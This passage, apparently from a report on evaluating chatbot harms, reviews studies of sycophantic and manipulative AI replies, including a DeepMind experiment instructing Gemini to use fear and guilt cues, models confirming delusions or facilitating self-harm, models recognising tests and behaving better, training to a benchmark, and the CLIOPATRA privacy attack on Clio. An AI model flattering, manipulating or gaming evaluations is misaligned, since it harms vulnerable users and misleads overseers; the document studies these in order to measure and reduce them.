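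Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. All participants then rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

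| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling in the right | Decrease in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or as AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The live chat is the best guide to ordinary use, and it had the smallest effects. The margin of error around the 10% figure is roughly 5% to 15%. People probably hold firmer views about a quarrel they have had than about one they have just read about, so experiments with imagined situations may exaggerate the effect of a reply.

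Neither a warm style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a measurable difference to either rating. A machine-like reply that endorsed the user did as much damage as a friendly one. A deployer therefore can't fix this problem by making the coach sound colder or labelling its replies "AI-generated". Training a model to be warm can still do harm, because it makes the model's answers less accurate.

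The percentages compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who received critical ones. Nobody in these experiments wrote about the dispute without getting advice, so the results don't show how much the sycophantic replies hardened people's positions and how much the critical replies softened them. Some participants in the live chat may have been right, in which case the agreeable model gave them sound advice. All three experiments measured intentions, and Cheng and colleagues do not report whether anybody later apologised.

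*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests one way the effect might work. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but it gives reviewers something easy to look for in a log. If a user describes an argument with her daughter and the coach never mentions what the daughter might think, the reply deserves a closer look.

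Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. These results support the argument that user ratings reward sycophancy, but they don't establish the "dependence" in the paper's title, which would take longer than one conversation to develop. According to Fortune (2026), Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said that sycophantic replies affect people even when they recognise the sycophancy. If so, noticing flattery protects people less than noticing a chatbot's attempt to keep them talking when they say goodbye, perhaps because people who know they are being flattered can still believe they were right.

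### A chatbot with a hidden goal

In nine Google DeepMind studies, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal. The studies covered three topics in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100, or chose how to divide the money, both before and after chatting with the model for at least five exchanges.

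For one group, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct the model to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another, they gave the model only the goal and instructed it not to deceive or invent facts. The comparison group read cards with arguments for one side instead of using a chatbot. Afterwards, participants could spend part of their bonus in line with their view, for example by donating to a campaign or paying for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the charities and supplements did not exist.

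The researchers report odds ratios. Among people who began by preferring the fund that the model opposed, 327 of 502 (65%) switched after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 153 of 435 (35%) with the cards. The odds of switching were 327 to 175, or 1.87, with the manipulative version and 153 to 282, or 0.54, with the cards, so the odds ratio is about 3.4. Readers who take this to mean that more than three times as many people switched will overestimate the effect, because the share who switched didn't quite double.

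| Outcome, compared with the cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, model told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides, model given only the goal | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Committed money, model told to manipulate | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |
| Committed money, model given only the goal | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards. An asterisk marks results too uncertain to rule that out.

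The chatbot changed people's stated views more reliably than it got them to part with money. It clearly did both only in finance. Even there, the studies can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation, because no group talked to an honest chatbot that was only trying to help them decide. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped participants understand the technical details of the funds better than the cards did, so some of the people who switched may have been persuaded by good reasons.

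In the policy conversations, a model grader found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies when the system prompt told the model to use them and in 8.8% when it gave only the goal. Both versions changed minds about equally well. One likely reason is that the model given only the goal still had plenty of ordinary arguments. Another is that some cues backfired. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end in a change of view, while those that disparaged a group of people, or cast doubt on sources such as the news, were more likely to. However, the individual cues were not assigned at random, so the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

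The cue counts are also unreliable on hard cases. The grader was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a harder set, where human raters also agreed poorly. Measurement errors like these tend to hide a real link between cues and outcomes.

Cues may still matter in some settings. The researchers counted them only in the policy conversations, not in the health studies, where 55% of people switched supplement after talking to the version with manipulative instructions, compared with 41% for the version that had only the goal. That difference is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that an instruction to manipulate can do extra damage, and it is the paper's most relevant result for anyone deploying a health coach.

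The low odds ratios for health are also less reassuring than they look. The health cards were written as reviews from focus groups, and they changed more minds than the cards on policy or finance, so the chatbot was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because the model's safety training made it stick to its script. A better-informed chatbot might have more influence on people's health decisions.

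Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit money on health and policy, but their existing beliefs strengthened less. A company that tested only in Britain, or only asked people what they believed, could miss this.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

Researchers can't tell from a single conversation whether someone comes to rely on a chatbot. In March 2025, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a longer trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The team randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

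People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with others. This is not a result of the randomisation, though readers often take it as the trial's main result. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

The randomised comparisons were more mixed. Voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but the advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but somewhat less dependent. A company could therefore call personal conversations safe or harmful, depending on which outcome it chose to report. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks without one would have been better. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers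 would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by asking some regular users to cut down.

### The people these studies miss

All four programmes relied largely on adults who had signed up for research, and most of the experiments lasted less than an hour. It is unclear which way this biases the results. The experiments may understate the effects, because someone paid to talk to Jessie has no attachment to her and may leave as soon as the task is done, whereas a person who has confided in a companion for a year may find leaving much harder. De Freitas's team found that people were as easy to keep in a conversation after five minutes of prior chat as after 15, but this is weak evidence about what happens after a year. Participants may also stay or agree because they think the researchers want them to, which would exaggerate the effects.

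Another weakness is the low stakes. Giving up part of a three-dollar bonus for a supplement is a real choice, but its consequences are much less serious than those of stopping epilepsy medication. People may be more careful when their health depends on the answer, but they may also be more frightened and readier to accept whatever reassurance they get.

An average across all users can hide harm to the people a deployer should worry about most. Suppose that 2% of users are highly susceptible, the share that Williams and colleagues used in their training experiment, and that 10% of people follow a piece of dangerous advice when the coach gives it neutrally. If a manipulative version raises this to 60% among the susceptible but affects nobody else, the overall rate rises from 10% to 11%. A trial would need about 14,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference,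 more than took part in all nine of DeepMind's studies together. A trial that recruited only susceptible people would need fewer than 20 in each group.

The published averages are reasonable evidence that ordinary people respond to these tactics, but they do little to rule out much stronger responses in some people. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of sycophancy held up across demographic groups and personality traits, and was stronger in people who considered the adviser objective. But none of these studies set out to recruit people who were suicidal or delusional, because exposing them to harmful replies would be dangerous.

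### A trial that a deployer could run

A deployer can avoid part of this problem by removing suspected manipulation instead of adding it. Suppose the health coach already answers every goodbye with a reminder about the user's streak. The company could replace the reminder with a plain goodbye for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and nobody would be treated worse than before. This design would be wrong for advice to halve blood pressure tablets, because the company can tell from the log alone that such advice is unsafe and should correct it for everyone at once.

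Participants should be adults who have agreed to take part. The invitation can say that the coach's wording will vary and that the company will send surveys. It can leave out which wording is being tested, as long as the company explains this afterwards. An ethics committee outside the company should approve the plan. Anyone who shows signs of a crisis should leave the trial and get help. Lonely or anxious users who are not in crisis should be able to join, with closer supervision, because excluding them would repeat the main weakness of the published research.

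The main outcome should be something users care about, such as the share who report a week later that the coach got them to stay or exercise when they had meant to stop. If the company expects 15% with the reminder and 10% without it, it needs roughly 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a fifth of them are lonely, each group would have only 140 lonely people, too few to detect anything but a large effect, so the company should recruit a higher proportion of lonely people than it has among its users. It could survey participants after one month and three months about loneliness, time with other people and reliance on the coach.

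The company should assign each person to one version for the whole trial, because the coach's memory could otherwise carry the effect of one version into the other. It should also survey everyone it assigned, including those who have stopped using the app. If the reminder keeps unhappy users from leaving, a survey inside the app will reach them but miss the unhappy users who left the other group. Comparing only active users could make either version look better than it is. Emailing the survey, and paying people the same for answering whether or not they still use the coach, would reduce this problem.

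Someone independent should be able to see the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group is doing worse. The company should publish its plan beforehand, including the result that would make it drop the reminder. Otherwise it will be tempted to keep the reminder because people spent longer in the app, and work by De Freitas's team suggests a manipulative goodbye would have the same effect.

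## Testing a chatbot before release

A company needs good reason to think its chatbot is safe before it runs a trial with real people. Until then, it can test the chatbot in conversations with invented users, whom a dangerous reply can't hurt. Invented users can also stand in for suicidal and delusional people, whom researchers can't ethically expose to harmful replies. The main weakness of these tests is that they cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

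### Building the test

Testers can take their scenarios from the codebook, writing several for each label. One scenario might test whether the health coach supports unsupervised changes of medicine. The woman with the blood pressure tablets mentions feeling light-headed, talks about her walks, and twenty messages later asks about halving her dose. Each scenario should also state what counts as a pass, because a kind tone may sway testers who decide this only after reading the replies. To pass this one, the coach would have to connect her question with the light-headedness and refer her to a doctor or pharmacist before she changes anything.

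Some test scenarios should contain no danger, because a chatbot that told everyone to go to hospital would pass a test made up only of emergencies. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a public test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Ten of the test's 100 simulated users are at no risk, and chatbots lose marks for treating clearly harmless remarks as signs of danger.

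A simulated user is usually a second language model given a description of the person it should play. In VERA-MH, clinicians divided the other 90 users equally among low, medium and high risk, and the team assigned traits such as age and social isolation at random. Making the model write like a person was harder. Early simulated users sent several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues added instructions on style and told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer, and many then left in apparent frustration.

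Test conversations should run through the finished app, or an exact copy with the same system prompt, saved notes and filters. Many published tests instead use the API, which lets other software send messages straight to the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two routes for ChatGPT in 20-turn conversations, most of them about mania, psychosis or conspiracies, and found large differences. The same API model also gave different results two months apart. A deployer that rents a model should therefore repeat its tests on a schedule, even if it has changed nothing itself.

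Some of the conversations need to be very long. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the study that produced the 28 codes, gave newer models excerpts from the logs of 18 users who had come to harm. Models failed to discourage self-harm after 30.0% of suicidal messages when they saw only the excerpt, and after 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added before it. Only long conversations had that much history, so these cases may also have been harder in other ways. But a separate analysis that adjusted for how the chatbot had already behaved linked each extra 100 messages to a drop of about 4 percentage points in how often models discouraged harm. Testers can create a long conversation with little effort by loading a saved history before the critical message.

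A model grader can then score every reply if its questions are narrow. VERA-MH's first grader read the whole rubric and returned a rating that nobody could explain. The current one answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about whether the chatbot did something harmful or left out something important. The most serious questions come first, and each answer determines the next question, so the developer can see which fault lowered the rating. Clinicians who used this method had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.77 with one another, and the model graders agreed with them about as well. A deployer's clinicians should check some of the replies the grader passed, as well as those it failed, to find faults it missed.

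Finally, the testers run the same scenarios through the version already in use. Conversations with simulated users diverge after the first reply, so each scenario needs several runs. The company should decide beforehand which results would block the release. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o without such a test for sycophancy. Cost is not a good reason to skip this, since Belli and colleagues estimate that a full VERA-MH evaluation of one provider costs about $220.

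### OpenAI's October 2025 scores

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to improve its replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. Each test used more than 1,000 conversations, and a model grader judged whether the replies broke OpenAI's policy. The share judged not to break it rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

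The asterisks on the two August scores in OpenAI's table mean that the tests were created after the August version launched, not that the scores are statistically doubtful. OpenAI therefore released that version without knowing how it would score, and people used it for seven weeks before the replacement arrived.

OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, and states that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The results therefore don't mean that the August version mishandled 73% of all conversations about mental health. Selecting cases this way also exaggerates improvement. Suppose an old and a new version each fail 5% of conversations, but fail in different kinds of conversation. On a test made only from the old version's failures, the old version would score close to zero and the new one about 95%, although neither is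 safer overall.

OpenAI published two other comparisons at the same time, and both show smaller gains.

| Comparison | Fall in bad replies, mental health | Fall in bad replies, emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard test cases, August to October version | 90% | 95% |
| Estimate for real traffic, August to October version | 65% | 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings of hard cases, GPT-4o to new GPT-5 | 39% | 42% |

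The first row is derived from the scores. Mental health failures, for example, fell from 72.7% to 7.4%. The clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o rather than the August version, so their row isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, all three comparisons favour the new version, so the update probably helped. The estimate for real traffic is probably the best guide to how much it helped, although it depends on OpenAI's own method of finding and judging these conversations.

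The addendum also shows why a release test should cover more than the behaviour the company set out to fix. On a set of short factual questions, the share of answers containing invented facts rose slightly, from 49% to 52%.

### Scores for 2026 models

OpenAI has included mental health and emotional reliance in its standard pre-release tests since GPT-5.1. For 2026 models, it also uses simulated users who react to each reply and try to draw out a bad one. The August system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of the chatbot's messages in these conversations that complied with policy. The GPT-5.6 family includes the models Sol and Luna.

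| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

Sol's score of 0.981 can't be compared with the 0.926 from October 2025 to show progress, because the earlier test judged the last reply in a fixed conversation, while this one judges every reply in a conversation that changes as it goes. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores between system cards, because its policies, graders and test cases change.

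The fall in the self-harm score is more informative, because every model in the table was given the same test. Sol broke policy in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, and OpenAI calls the difference statistically significant. OpenAI released Sol anyway, saying that bad replies had not increased when it tried the model on real users. Both results could be right, since the offline tests are run without the filters and other safeguards in the live app. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a trial on ordinary users could miss a rise unless the trial was very large. Outsiders would need to know how many such conversations the trial included before accepting OpenAI's reassurance.

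The same card gives OpenAI's first separate scores for users under 18. Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm, 0.921 on emotional reliance and 0.808 on eating disorders. The June model scored 0.635 on eating disorders, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. If that applies to eating disorders, the test must be small, because a gap that wide would be significant with about 50 independent conversations for each model.

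OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as Sol on all its safety tests, and better in all six categories for under-18s. It also reports significant gains on tests in which no single message reveals the user's intent and the model has to infer the danger from the whole conversation. These tests resemble the health coach's problem more closely than tests in which the user openly mentions suicide.

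### Three public tests

Published tests let a deployer compare models from different companies before renting one. Spiral-Bench, by the researcher Sam Paech, is the simplest of the three described here. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that the model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The article also reports that in the 2025 launch results, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Newer versions have since replaced these models, so the scores mainly show how widely models differed in 2025.

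DelusionEval replays excerpts from real conversations. Each excerpt has up to 20 messages and shows a behaviour the researchers wanted to test. At each user message, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. A grader scores the reply and the test then discards it, so the model's next reply also follows from what the original chatbot wrote. The table gives the share of replies that showed each kind of behaviour.

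| Model | Delusional content | Relationship behaviour, such as romantic interest | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original logs | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better when Moore and colleagues ran it again. They expected this because they had picked excerpts in which the first run went badly. They add that the original chats may have had system prompts and memories that the replay lacks, so DelusionEval may underestimate the problem in some live products. Comparing a new model only with the original logs would therefore exaggerate its improvement. The improvement from the rerun GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is a fairer measure and is still large.

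Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had the lowest sycophancy rate (9.9%), but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies where it should have, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Averaging across categories would hide this failure, which matters a great deal if users may be suicidal.

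VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. Each simulated user holds two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. The grader then rates whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, was supportive and stayed within the limits of an AI. In May 2026, Belli and colleagues reported results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 as a grid of 20 figures for each model. They concede that this makes models harder to rank. Still, it helps deployers decide what to fix, because a chatbot that notices risk but never mentions human help needs different changes from one that notices nothing. Several of the researchers work for Spring Health, a mental health company. In February, the company announced in *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) that earlier results had exposed gaps in chatbots'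 replies.

None of the three is designed to test whether a product pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye or presses them to buy an upgrade. Whoever deploys a companion app would have to write those scenarios.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the health coach completes 3,000 independent test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, and at higher failure rates the chance would be lower. The company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. If users hold a million such conversations a month, the result is compatible with almost 1,000 failures a month.

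If a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of conversations gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. A perfect result on VERA-MH's recommended 200 conversations would therefore support only a rate below about 1.5%. Repeated runs with the same simulated user may add less evidence than their number suggests. If 3,000 conversations come from 100 simulated users with 30 runs each, and the coach tends to fail with the same users every time, the evidence is closer to 100 independent conversations, which supports a rate below about 3%. The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the test, so 3,000 chats about blood pressure would not show how the coach treats someone with an eating disorder.

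The chance of seeing a harmful reply also grows with the length of the conversation, so a failure rate that looks small for a single reply can be serious for a heavy user. If a coaching chatbot has a 0.5% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation of n turns is 1 − 0.995^n. That is about 10% over 20 turns and 39% over 100.

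Real turns are not independent. Once the coach has told the woman that half a dose is fine, it will probably stand by that advice, so harmful replies tend to cluster in the same conversations. The share of conversations affected could be anywhere from 0.5%, if every reply in those conversations were harmful, to 50%, if no conversation contained more than one harmful reply. The DelusionEval results also suggest that the rate at each turn rises as a conversation gets longer, in which case a rate measured over 20 turns would be too low for the next 80. A company should therefore report both the share of replies that are harmful and the share of conversations that contain a harmful reply.

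### How a test can mislead

Simulated users may behave too reasonably. VERA-MH's users leave when they stop getting anything useful, but the people in the court cases kept going for months, far beyond VERA-MH's limit of 30 turns. Clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, and Belli and colleagues warn that the right standard is unclear, because people don't write to chatbots the way they talk to therapists. VERA-MH's personas also reflect mainly American users and write only in English. Replays of real logs avoid artificial wording, but the user in a replay can't react to a better reply. Using both methods gives a deployer a fuller picture.

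A model used as a grader can share the faults of the model it grades. If it was trained on similar ratings, it may also rate a warm, agreeable reply as more acceptable than a careful reader would. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.1 graded every model, including the closely related GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's good scores may be right, but they would be more convincing if another company's model or human readers had given them. The accuracy figure the researchers quote comes from their earlier study, in which a different model did the labelling. Belli and colleagues found that model graders agreed with one another at 0.78, but graders that agree could still be making the same mistakes.

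The written rules can also be flawed. OpenAI's score of 0.976 for emotional reliance means a grader found few breaches of the company's policy. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about which replies were desirable, so some of them would probably have objected to replies that the policy allows.

Companies can also train a chatbot to pass a particular test, sometimes without meaning to. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach its models what a good reply looks like and to grade their replies. That is a sensible way to improve a model, but the model may score well partly because it has learned the guides' examples. Anyone can download VERA-MH's 100 personas, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could tune a model to them. The best protection is to keep some scenarios away from everyone who trains the model or edits the system prompt. Similarly, when OpenAI tested whether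 prompts could get Astra to give forbidden help, half the prompts came from an attacking model whose output the company had kept out of the training data.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI looked for this in simulated coding tasks by reading the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. This awareness did not necessarily distort the results. GPT-6 Sol had about 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 37% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which a model had shown awareness.

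That check has limits, because a model could recognise a test without writing that it has, and the figures come from coding rather than emotional conversations. An artificial user who reveals three danger signs in tidy order may be easier to recognise as a test than a coding task is. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by basing it on real conversations, with the users' permission and their identities removed, and by leaving in the typing errors, changes of subject and long stretches where nothing is wrong.

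## Estimating how often it happens in real conversations

A company can't use test scores to estimate how many of its users receive harmful replies, because testers choose the conversations. It can't use the logs of the 19 harmed users either. It needs a random sample of real conversations, but these are private and serious harm is rare. If harm occurs in 1 conversation in 1,300, someone who reads 1,000 at random has a 46% chance of finding no cases. To find 100 cases, they would have to read about 130,000 private conversations.

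### Counting without showing anyone the text

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has a model do the reading instead. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool it built for this. An analyst writes questions about the conversations, such as what task the user is working on. Claude answers them for each conversation and leaves out private details. The tool turns each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings. Claude then writes a title and description for each group. The analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each group but not the conversations. For yes-or-no questions, the tool just counts the answers.

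Clio also discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model deletes any description that still includes private information. If the woman with the blood pressure tablets asked Claude her question, an analyst might see it only as part of a group about changing prescribed doses. If only three users had asked, Clio would discard the group. This protects their privacy but can also hide a new and rare fault, so a company worried about a particular fault should check for it directly instead of waiting for a group to appear.

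In a trial on 19,476 invented chats, Clio sorted 94% into the right subject category. That is good evidence that it can recognise subjects, but recognising a delusion is harder. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues do not offer a formal privacy guarantee, which they consider difficult to apply to written descriptions.

Later work supports their caution. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that plants conversations designed to land in the same group as a target's, then looks for the target's details in the group's description. The attack extracted private information from 39% of the chats it targeted. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that such planting is impractical, partly because the company doesn't reveal which dates it sampled until a study ends. It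 also reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. But they worked from published descriptions, so their failure is weak evidence that planting conversations wouldn't work.

The descriptions can also make conversations sound worse than they were. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. It advises including an option such as "nothing notable". The instructions for writing descriptions also slightly favour those that clearly describe harmful behaviour. An estimate of prevalence should therefore be based on counts from questions that allow "none" as an answer, and should use the descriptions only as illustrations.

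### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied this method to 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations on the consumer version of Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call it potential because a log seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did next.

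A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one for the three kinds of disempowerment potential, using the scale none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

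| Rating | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the chatbot | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
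| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or may be unsafe | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the chatbot | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user cannot get through the day without it | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to it as a supreme authority | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Each of the three kinds of severe potential occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and mild cases occurred in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, although they expect rates to differ between companies.

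The severe category leaves out some very dangerous replies. In one example, rated moderate in the classifier's instructions, a user with stage 3 cancer gives up chemotherapy for alternative remedies, and the chatbot supports the decision over more than 15 messages. In another, rated mild, a user wants to stop antidepressants abruptly, and the chatbot doesn't properly challenge the false belief behind the plan. For unsafe medical advice, the combined rate of moderate and severe reality distortion, about 1 in 200, is probably a better starting point than the severe rate of 1 in 1,300, even though it includes many less serious replies.

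The ratings for values and actions mostly describe how much the user hands over to Claude. According to Anthropic, users asked for verdicts and scripts, which Claude provided, and were not "passively manipulated". The study therefore gives no rate for threats, guilt or pleas to stay. The most common mechanism of reality distortion was agreement with what the user already believed, often about what another person was thinking. Outright invention was rare. In most of the groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

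Rates varied by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health and wellness or society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of conversations but had a rate below 1%, which lowers the overall average. A company whose health-coaching chatbot gets no programming conversations can therefore expect a rate closer to 5% than to Claude's overall average, though its own model and system prompt could move the rate either way.

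The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who follows bad advice may never return to mention it. That is plausible, but they checked this part of the classifier on only a handful of examples, so false alarms could also have inflated the figures.

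### How well the ratings matched a person's

To check a classifier, someone has to read some conversations. Sharma and colleagues read conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic had checked an earlier usage study in a similar way, with conversations from users who had agreed to provide them.

One person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, which made 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74.3% of the time and came within one level 96.3% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy on a four-level scale, where random guesses would do so 62.5% of the time if the person's ratings were spread evenly. The second figure also counts confusing moderate with severe as agreement, because they are one level apart, but the headline rates depend on distinguishing them.

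The researchers had deliberately included many conversations that looked severe. This helps to check whether the classifier recognises serious cases, but 50 conversations are far too few to show how often it rates an ordinary one as severe. The results for authority projection suggest that it does raise false alarms. That rating is meant to identify users who submit to the chatbot, but in the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, users made the chatbot call them "Master" or act as their servant.

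The first screening step also loses cases. In a trial on 5,000 of the shared conversations, the screening discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. The trial used Opus's ratings as the standard, so it can't reveal cases that both models missed.

### The increase during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, but it keeps those that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifier on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

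Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, which may have contributed to the increase. However, a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the rate climbed over several months. Conversations also shifted towards personal subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too, so the shift can't explain the whole increase. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started pressing the buttons.

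Another explanation is that better models gave people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so disempowering conversations made up a larger share of what remained. The share of thumbs-up ratings did rise, from 75.7% to 83.6%. If users liked all the disempowering conversations, this change alone would have increased those conversations' share of the total by about a tenth. That seems too little to account for a sharp rise, although the mix of conversations that users liked may also have changed.

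A company can prepare for this problem by scoring a random sample of all its traffic every month with the same classifier, and keeping the counts after it deletes the conversations. It could then tell whether a rise occurred only among people who give feedback. Running a fixed set of conversations through each new model would show how much of the rise came from changes in the model.

### What users and a preference model reward

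For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Approval was also above average when people had adopted a false belief and acted on it, but below average when they had taken an action they seemed to regret. Ratings therefore seem to reveal harm mainly when the user has noticed it, and a company that relies on them could mistake a worsening problem for success. But the ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show whether users would have preferred a more careful reply to the same message.

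Sharma and colleagues then tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict ratings for use in training, would favour disempowering replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to elicit such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the highest-rated reply from increasingly large sets of them. If the model strongly favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed.

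This preference model would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not correct it either. This is a milder result than that of Shapira and colleagues, whose reward models often scored agreement higher. Sharma and colleagues add that the true effect may be smaller than they measured, because the model that labelled the replies was inconsistent. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. Both replies recommend eating, then doing more work on the report. The reply labelled disempowering differs mainly in giving orders, while the other asks what seems doable. Few people would call the reply that gives orders harmful, and some users in that situation would prefer it.

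### Why OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's

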